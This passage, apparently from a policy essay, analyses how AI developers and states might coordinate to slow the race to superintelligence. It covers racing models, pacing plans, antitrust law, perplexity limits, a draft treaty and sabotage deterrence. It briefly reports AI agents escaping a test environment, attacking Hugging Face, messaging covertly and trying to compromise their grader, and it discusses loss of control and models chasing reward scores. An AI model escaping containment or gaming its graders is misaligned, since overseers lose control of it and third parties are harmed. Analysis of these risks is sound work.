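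$$s=\min\left(1,\frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team in capability. A leader that is twice as far ahead can therefore be twice as careful, up to complete safety.

The next table gives the average chance of disaster over all possible draws, using the paper's formulas with $\mu=1$. At that value, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

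| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $e=1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, $e=0.5$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, $e=1$ | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, $e=0.5$ | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, development is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak compensates by cutting precautions, and rivals that expect this cut theirs too. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, because a team with a narrow lead could lose it by taking many precautions.

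More teams usually make disaster more likely. The exception is when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With $\mu=4$ and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

These percentages are not estimates of the real risk, because nobody knows $\mu$ or $e$. The results also depend on the strong assumptions that each team settles on one safety level, the winner takes everything, and precautions always slow a team down. In reality, a developer whose AI models keep breaking out of tests may be slowed by having too few precautions. The model also counts any safe win as a success, whatever the winner then does with its power.

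The model also shows why an agreement would be valuable but hard to keep. Take two teams with $\mu=1$ and $e=1$ that don't know their capabilities. If they race, each can expect a payoff of 0.25. If both promise complete safety, each can expect 0.50. But if one of them secretly cuts its safety level to about 0.82, its expected payoff rises to 0.54 and its partner's falls to 0.33. Since either team can gain slightly by cheating, each needs to see what precautions the other is taking.

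### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge, and OpenAI promised something similar in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI committed to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

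The timing is the best feature of this promise. It could be triggered up to two years before AGI, so it would take effect before takeoff began and could work even if takeoff lasted two weeks. But triggering it in time requires a good forecast, and the Charter doesn't say who would make that forecast.

OpenAI's charter doesn't define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", or say whether assistance would include staff, chips or model weights. OpenAI planned to settle these details case by case, which would mean negotiating with a rival that was about to win. By late 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts suggested that the trigger for assistance might not be far off, although they covered all developers together, so the chance for any one rival was lower. OpenAI would also have had to decide that the rival deserved its help, and no outsider could have forced it to help.

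OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the promise and the cap on investors' profits as parts of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. OpenAI removed the cap in 2025. The Charter was still on its website in June 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published that April, omits the promise. It says only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI could do that while continuing to compete. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. The principles do not repeal the promise, so its formal status is unclear, but relying on it would be unwise.

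Altman preferred many projects to one. Euronews quotes him comparing AGI to a "ring of power" and arguing that the solution is "for no one to have the ring". If OpenAI joined the leading project, there would be one fewer racer, but also one fewer company able to compete with the winner or offer a government an alternative supplier. The racing model includes only the reduction in racers.

### The pacing plan of September 2026

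On 12 September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on the industry to slow down, both because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because of an accident at OpenAI in July. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system grading them.

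Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. In the illustrative one-year takeoff, the extra time would double or triple how long they have.

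Anthropic committed to the first step at once. The second step would do the most to constrain a leader, but the plan set no concrete limit for companies to follow. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours. This showed they were willing to talk, but they had not yet promised each other anything specific.

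The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that companies should set standards voluntarily while legislatures work on laws, because laws take time. This is sensible if takeoff may be fast. But an American company that promises its competitors to slow down may be breaking the law.

### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement without considering any justification, such as deals among competitors to produce less. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a court might treat a joint pause this way, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop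 or release products.

The legal risk depends on how the agreement is designed. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until researchers have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the companies sign a contract to pause together, they risk outright condemnation.

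As a compromise, each company could sign separately with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. Firm commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

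Safety may not be an adequate defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thinks courts might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not party to any sale. But a company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused, so its lawyers may advise against even a pause they expect courts to uphold. Felstead has the same worry about joint safety testing and information sharing.

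Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google within a week of Amodei's essay. They filed in a federal court in California on 18 September, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They accuse the companies of reducing the value of paid subscriptions by agreeing to slow AI development, and they want to represent other subscribers across the country. They say most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when rival executives publicly agreed with Amodei. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they say it began in July, when leading developers signed a statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

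The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The case was still at an early stage on 3 October, and the court had not certified a class (Levine, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, 2026).

The public statements alone look like weak evidence of an agreement. An executive who says the industry should slow down has not agreed to delay a product, and Anthropic kept releasing new models that autumn. If the companies adopted a common numerical limit, a plaintiff would have a much stronger case.

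Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies could start providing assurance about safety without waiting for an exemption or a law. Both may be right, because a company can adopt stricter tests on its own but takes a legal risk if it promises a competitor that it will stop training.

Holland & Knight, a law firm, finds that existing law only partly protects companies from antitrust liability. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act softens antitrust rules for joint research, but a pacing agreement restricts research. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could state in guidance that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, as an earlier Lawfare article proposed. That would reassure companies about federal prosecutors, but states and private plaintiffs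 could still sue.

Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop at specified thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Congress is unlikely to do this soon. In a one-year takeoff, companies might get an antitrust waiver in time to use it, but in a two-week takeoff they would need to have one before the takeoff began.

### Does pacing protect the incumbents?

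Antitrust law rightly treats such agreements with suspicion, because established companies can use safety as an excuse to weaken competition. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* accuses Anthropic of doing this, arguing that heavy regulation would "strangle new companies in the cradle" because only rich firms could afford to comply. It also objects to the choice of evaluators. One of METR's funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic is also paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, \$1 billion over five years.

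Amodei has said the best way to pace AI is to regulate all leading American developers, which would at least stop them from writing the rules among themselves. Regulators can reduce the burden on small firms by exempting them, as California does from most of the duties in its safety law. These measures address the complaint about compliance costs better than the one about evaluators, whose independence matters more if companies rely on them to check one another.

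A slowdown can preserve or erase the leader's advantage, depending on the type of limit. If every company stops for six weeks, a leader that is four months ahead will still be four months ahead when they restart. If every company has to stop at the same level of capability, the second company reaches that level four months after the leader and the lead disappears. A start-up a year behind could catch up too. A leader that cared only about its market position would therefore prefer a fixed-length pause to a capability cap, so critics should be more suspicious if it proposes only pauses.

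### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. It sets out four layers of oversight: controls on the models themselves, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The controls are meant to cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to stop models from breaking into other people's systems.

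The one-page document sets no limit on the speed of development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the document "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no standard method of testing. Two companies could each pass an audit without learning much about the other, which is a serious weakness in an agreement among rivals. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could fix this. But the accord doesn't change antitrust law, so they would take a legal risk if they used those meetings to discuss limits on training.

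Trump could punish a signatory that ignored the accord. His administration had already put Anthropic under pressure within days during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. But on the day of the signing he promised not to "stifle" AI, so he seems unlikely to punish the leading company for moving too fast.

### Pauses by one company

In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asking all AI developers to pause large training runs for six months. None did. Felstead thinks none could be confident the others would follow. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their work without a promise from the other.

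After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and its work on its next Astra model, according to Holland & Knight. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI's agents had escaped again the previous weekend and that the company was pausing training for a second time. OpenAI later wrote that in September it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". It complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers were working to comparable standards.

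On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next flagship model. The delay did not follow a specific incident. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

How far such a delay sets a developer back depends on the speed of takeoff. If a leader that is four months ahead stops for six weeks and its rival doesn't, the lead falls to about 2.6 months. Assuming the ten evenly spaced doublings used earlier, the leader's advantage would fall from about 10 times to 4.5 times in the one-year takeoff, but only from 1.12 to 1.08 times in the twenty-year takeoff. In the two-week takeoff, the pause wouldn't change the gap, because the leader would still finish before its rival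 started. These figures overstate the setback to Anthropic, which continued with smaller projects.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check this delay any more than they can check Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. It also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in its registration document of 26 October. The delay is more credible because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in such a document, and Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that Anthropic did move something. Rivals could use investor disclosures to check one another's past decisions, but these documents appear too rarely to reveal a secret training run in time.

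Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. A company can be cautious if its shareholders tolerate a short delay, but a rival can't plan around a pause that the other company can end whenever it likes. According to Felstead, Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify. Each company would then need to trust the other's evaluators, or at least a measure that both could calculate.

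### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI proposed such a measure on 30 November. Before a developer teaches a language model to follow instructions or solve problems, it trains the model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Log-perplexity measures how badly it predicts, on average, over a text of $N$ tokens it has not seen:

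$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower value means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.99 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 37%, and a value of 0.70 means about 50%.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He suggests that developers agree not to pass a first limit until they can monitor models well enough, for example with a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. He thinks AI might find many improvements to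 pretraining in a short time as soon as 2027, and that safety research probably won't keep up.

A limit on perplexity would apply to unreleased models, and it would account for improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computing power misses. But OpenAI measured these perplexity figures on internal code that its competitors can't see. Pachocki acknowledges that companies use different test data and that the figure doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model can reach, so a small improvement near that minimum could mean a large gain in ability. The figure also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining.

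In Anthropic's reply of 4 December, Kaplan focused on that last weakness. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that he compared OpenAI's models using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
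| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. OpenAI had improved o1 and o3 through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Kaplan argued that a limit on pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, and that badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase its score instead of doing what people want. He would combine checks including capability benchmarks, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, resident auditors, and a waiting period before a new model works on its successor.

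In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz says perplexity is useful but misses at least half the picture. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph despite being almost three years apart. A leading developer that was especially good at reinforcement learning could therefore keep to a perplexity limit and still pull far ahead. This comparison is strong evidence against using perplexity alone, though OpenAI had proposed using it alongside other evaluations.

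Publishing the figures also carries a risk that the racing model predicts. OpenAI acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer idea of its position. A rival that learned it was close behind might take fewer precautions, and OpenAI might then do the same. Disclosure would be safer if companies revealed as much about their precautions as about their capabilities.

### What a leader would lose by leaving

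The attempts of 2026 relied mainly on reputation. None of them would let a rival take a company to court for moving too fast.

| Attempt | Who can check it | Who can enforce it | What a leader would lose by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing plan | evaluators, at companies that admit them | nobody, unless governments turn it into law | goodwill among staff and the public |
| White House accord | an auditor that each company chooses | nobody in court; the president, through political pressure | favour with the White House |
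| Anthropic's delay | its evaluators; investors, to the extent of its disclosures | its own board | some of its reputation for caution |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | its own board | some trust in its safety work |
| Perplexity limits | nobody, until companies share a test or an auditor | nobody, until companies sign or a law requires it | its rivals' restraint |

Reputation can still affect what a company does. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works better if Anthropic is the leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that by leading, Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence too, and that it could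 set a good example from second place. The threat of losing recruits would also fade during takeoff, as AI took over the researchers' work.

A leader has more to lose if its rivals have promised restraint in exchange for the leader's restraint. Suppose the leader and the second project both stop just as the leader's takeoff would begin, with the second project four months behind. One then secretly resumes work, and the other notices after 30 days and also resumes. The next table shows the leader's eventual advantage, again assuming ten evenly spaced doublings.

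| Illustrative takeoff | Both keep the agreement, then resume together | The leader cheats for 30 days | The second project cheats for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks (fast) | about 1,000 times | about 1,000 times | about 1,000 times |
| One year (medium) | about 10 times | about 18 times | about 6 times |
| Twenty years (slow) | 1.12 times | 1.16 times | 1.09 times |

In the two-week takeoff, a leader that cheats finishes 16 days before its rival notices. The second project gains nothing by cheating for a month and has no way to threaten the leader. The leader might keep the agreement out of fear of a disaster, and the racing model suggests that a large lead would let it be careful. But its rivals would have to accept the leader's estimate of the danger, and they would have no say in what it did after succeeding. Companies would need to agree before anyone knew who would lead, with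 a trigger well before takeoff, like the one in OpenAI's Charter.

In the one-year takeoff, both sides have something to gain by cheating and something to lose if the other side responds. Fast detection helps a great deal, because if the second project noticed the cheating after five days instead of 30, the leader's advantage would rise only from about 10 times to 11. But the agreement weakens if the lead grows. A leader eight months ahead would be two-thirds of the way through takeoff before the second project began. Its advantage would be about 100 times, so it would have little reason to fear the second project's return to the race. The second project would then want stronger guarantees, which the leader would have less reason to give.

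In the twenty-year takeoff, a month of cheating gains so little that neither side has much reason to risk the agreement. Companies could also start with small promises and extend them as they learned to check one another. The greater danger is that the promises would lapse as managers, owners and competitors changed. OpenAI's promise to help a safer rival disappeared from its stated principles after eight years, less than half the length of this takeoff.

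## Testing agreements and deterrence between states

Two governments can agree to hold back their AI projects without breaking antitrust law, but neither can easily sue the other for cheating. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and the United States and China can each use their veto in the UN Security Council to block enforcement of its rulings. A leading state's rivals therefore have to rely on offering it benefits, withholding things it wants or threatening an attack.

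### A race that both sides might rather avoid

The usual argument for racing is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, so no state can afford to come second. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this for the sake of argument, and also assume that states understand the stakes and care most about their own survival. They then argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

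- A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the leading project before it succeeds.
- An AI that could defeat the armed forces of a superpower could also defeat its owner. The advantage would be decisive only if the AI improved very quickly, which would leave little time to learn how to control it.
- The few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones.

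The United States could avoid the first danger if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. The United States could also try to hide its project, though the data centres and electricity use would be hard to conceal. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for either side to spend time on safety.

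Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma. In their illustrative numbers, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. If one state thinks the other will hold back with probability $p$, it should do the same when

$$10p > 2p + (1-p)$$

which is true whenever $p$ is above one in nine. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give each side enough confidence to hold back.

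The result depends on the assumption that racing alone is worth much less than mutual restraint. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, each state would do better by racing whatever the other did, which is the prisoner's dilemma. A government that trusts its engineers to control the AI might well see its position that way. The third danger may also fail to deter the decision-makers, because they could be the ones who gain power over everyone else.

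In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. They regard the two outcomes as equally bad, so they race. An agreement that lowered the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10% would reverse their decision.

### When a moratorium would suit the leader

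Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, replace these fixed payoffs with a model of the race itself. Each of two states either races or pauses. The leader is ahead in capability by $\Delta$, and $\sigma$ measures how uncertain everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}$$

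A state that pauses has a safety level of 1. A state that races has a safety level $s$ of 0.85, so its superintelligence would escape control 15% of the time. Cutting precautions gives the racing state the equivalent of 0.15 extra capability against a rival that pauses. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth $1-W$, where $W$ is the size of the winner's advantage. A loss of control is worth $-C$ to each state.

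Suppose the lead is 0.1, the uncertainty is 0.1 and the winner takes everything ($W=1$). If both states pause, the leader wins 73% of the time and its AI is safe, so its expected payoff is 0.73. If it races alone, it wins 92% of the time, but with $C=3$ a win is worth only 0.85 − 0.15 × 3, or 0.40, so its expected payoff falls to 0.37. The next table gives the leader's payoffs for this case and for one in which the harm from a loss of control is only as large as the value of a safe win.

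| Cost of losing control | Leader's choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C=3$ | pause | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| $C=3$ | race | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| $C=1$ | pause | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| $C=1$ | race | 0.65 | 0.47 |

With $C=3$, pausing is in the leader's interest if it expects the rival to pause too. The rival would match the pause, because it gets slightly more by pausing (0.27) than by racing (0.25). With $C=1$, the leader would still prefer that both pause, but the rival would race if the leader paused, because it would get 0.44 by racing and only 0.27 by pausing. The leader therefore does better by racing too.

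Changing one assumption at a time shows what makes a moratorium easier or harder. Each entry below is the value that $C$ has to exceed, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Assumption | For the rival to match the leader's pause | For the leader to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| The loser of a safe race keeps 30% of the prize ($W=0.7$) | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Twice as much uncertainty ($\sigma=0.2$) | 1.2 | 1.4 |
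| Racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15% | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| A lead three times as large ($\Delta=0.3$) | 3.9 | 0 |

A larger lead makes the leader willing to pause on its own but makes the rival harder to satisfy. A rival with a 5% chance of winning a careful race has little to lose by taking risks. With $C=3$ and the larger lead, the leader pauses and the rival races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". A leader that wants a moratorium should therefore seek one before it is far ahead, or offer the rival a larger share of the benefits.

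The model understates how much states would lose from a moratorium. When both states "pause", one of them still wins the full prize, so the pause is equivalent to a race with perfect safety. A halt lasting decades would delay the prize. If the delay halved the prize's value to the leader, the leader's payoff from a joint pause would fall from 0.73 to 0.37, about what it would get by racing alone with $C=3$.

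A government's actions also depend on how bad it thinks a loss of control would be, even if it is wrong. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, and cite polls, open letters and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This is evidence of concern, but a government can pay for a safety institute without giving up anything it wants from AI. Scientists might do more than diplomats to bring about an agreement if they could demonstrate the danger to both governments.

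### Halting, sharing and building together

A lasting moratorium needs institutions to run it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a report from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares four possible futures and rates each for four kinds of catastrophe.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | low | low | low | medium |
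| American national project | high | low | high | high |
| Light regulation, as today | high | high | medium | medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | medium | low | high | medium |

The researchers who made these ratings think that superintelligence built soon would probably kill everyone. A reader who doubts that would rate the national project more favourably. But the off switch is useful even to people who don't want to halt now. It is the set of laws, inspectors and technical controls that would let governments stop dangerous AI work quickly if they later decided to.

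MIRI has also drafted a treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would put the United States and China at the head of a coalition that bans training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models. The halt might end once researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems, with strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to continue the work.

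The treaty would have to apply worldwide. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped without restraining anyone else, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Inspectors would start by finding the chips. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips in one place outside monitored sites. At the $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second per chip assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take five years to perform $10^{24}$ operations but only 18 days to perform $10^{22}$. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a similar system in which each advanced chip has a unique identifier and states report where their chips are. Inspectors would look for large undeclared stocks, since a few missing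 chips would matter little.

Limits on chips wouldn't be enough if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a permitted run of $10^{24}$ operations would match today's runs of $10^{26}$ in about four years. At the tenfold yearly gain implied by Epoch AI's 2026 figures, it would take about two years. The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances general AI. The coalition would enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblower protections and ordinary spying, on the grounds that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

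That method works less well as AI takes over the research, because inspectors can't rely on what a model tells them in an interview. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once somebody has trained an AI that can substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, and that controls on use would be more invasive. AI was already doing a growing part of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI by late 2026, so a treaty that covered only training might have come too late by then.

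A state could also cheat openly. The draft lets existing data centres keep running, so a state could expel the inspectors and start training. A site with 100,000 H100s would complete $10^{26}$ operations in 29 days, before an enforcer that needs 90 days could act. If the coalition had dismantled its chips and chip factories, a state that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version because governments are more likely to accept it, and they are counting on strong inspections and a will to enforce the rules.

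Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about inspection. They draw on research by Andrew Coe, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe into why arms control is rare. An inspection has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying without exposing its defences. This is easiest when the weapon looks different from civilian goods and has little to do with the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to meet both conditions, since it would need the largest data centres. This looked less likely by late 2026, because Anthropic was training most of its models with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations and could move chips between research and serving customers.

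Countries that give up their own projects may want something in return, and the draft offers them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was a similar bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. In the moratorium model, guaranteeing the loser 30% of the prize lowers the cost at which the rival will pause from 2.8 to 1.7. But the rival has to believe the guarantee, and a state that had won could keep the whole prize. Access to chips and models today is therefore more credible than a promised share of the prize later.

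Governments could go further and build advanced AI together. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis for a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would do the most advanced AI development while its members banned such work everywhere else. Each member could have its own engineers inside the project, which would make it much easier to detect a breach than if members had to inspect a rival from outside. But the consortium would be a single winner, and the country that hosted it might seize it. A remote switch like the one Bostrom proposed, with keys held by several countries, could reduce the risk of seizure.

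### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, an earlier decisive technology. On 14 June its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented the United Nations with a plan for an authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy production, from uranium mining onward. Inspectors could enter any country, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

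Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban and destroy the bombs, then discuss controls, and the veto would stay. The UN commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

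Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The American plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs and the knowledge to make more. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before it could check what the Soviet Union was building. A leading AI state and its rival would have the same dispute if the leader wanted to keep its best models until inspections had begun.

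The failure doesn't show that such agreements are impossible. Stalin had already ordered a Soviet bomb, so the chance that he would hold back may have been too low to produce restraint even in a trust dilemma. In 1972, when neither side was far ahead, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles. This precedent is discouraging for a winner-takes-all race, because a leader has most to give up when its lead is large, and it is a reason to negotiate while the gap between the United States and China is a few months and nobody has begun a takeoff.

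An AI halt would be easier than the Baruch Plan in one respect, because neither state has superintelligence yet. The 1946 plan required one side to give up a weapon it already had. In an AI halt, both states could stop at the same time, and the leader would keep its existing models.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States that can't agree to halt AI development might still be able to force each other to stop. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance would sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. Since each state would expect this, neither would make the attempt. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear deterrence depends on a secure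 second strike. MAIM depends instead on stopping a project before it succeeds, since retaliation afterwards might be impossible.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives precedents, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. Neither Germany nor Iran had nuclear weapons. North Korea had already tested one when the United States sabotaged its programme, but its arsenal was tiny compared with those of the United States and China. The report adds that the system would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage the other's projects.

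States may find it hard to detect a rival's AI advances. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, points out that spies can count chips and data centres more easily than they can spot a better algorithm. The Chinese developer DeepSeek surprised American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. A government may be dominated if it misses a breakthrough, or may start a war if it mistakes a new cloud computing service for a superintelligence project. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions the common assumption that great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival reached it.

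False alarms could outnumber correct ones even if a government's spies were good. Suppose that in any given month there is a 2% chance that a rival has begun a bid for dominance. Spies detect a real bid 90% of the time, and when there is no bid, they wrongly report one 5% of the time. Only 27% of their alarms would then be correct, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a harmless project.

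A threat also needs a red line, so that the rival knows what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks suggested drawing it at thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that a developer could approach this line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. For example, the share of Anthropic's research led by its AI rose sharply during 2026, but no particular percentage would have been a clear trigger for a Chinese attack.

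The threat might also be too weak. MIRI notes that developers who notice sabotage can restore an earlier saved version of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If sabotage disabled 11% of the leader's chips on the first day of a one-year takeoff, and research speed was proportional to computing power, it would delay the leader by about 45 days. A rival four months behind would have to disable a quarter of the chips to draw level.

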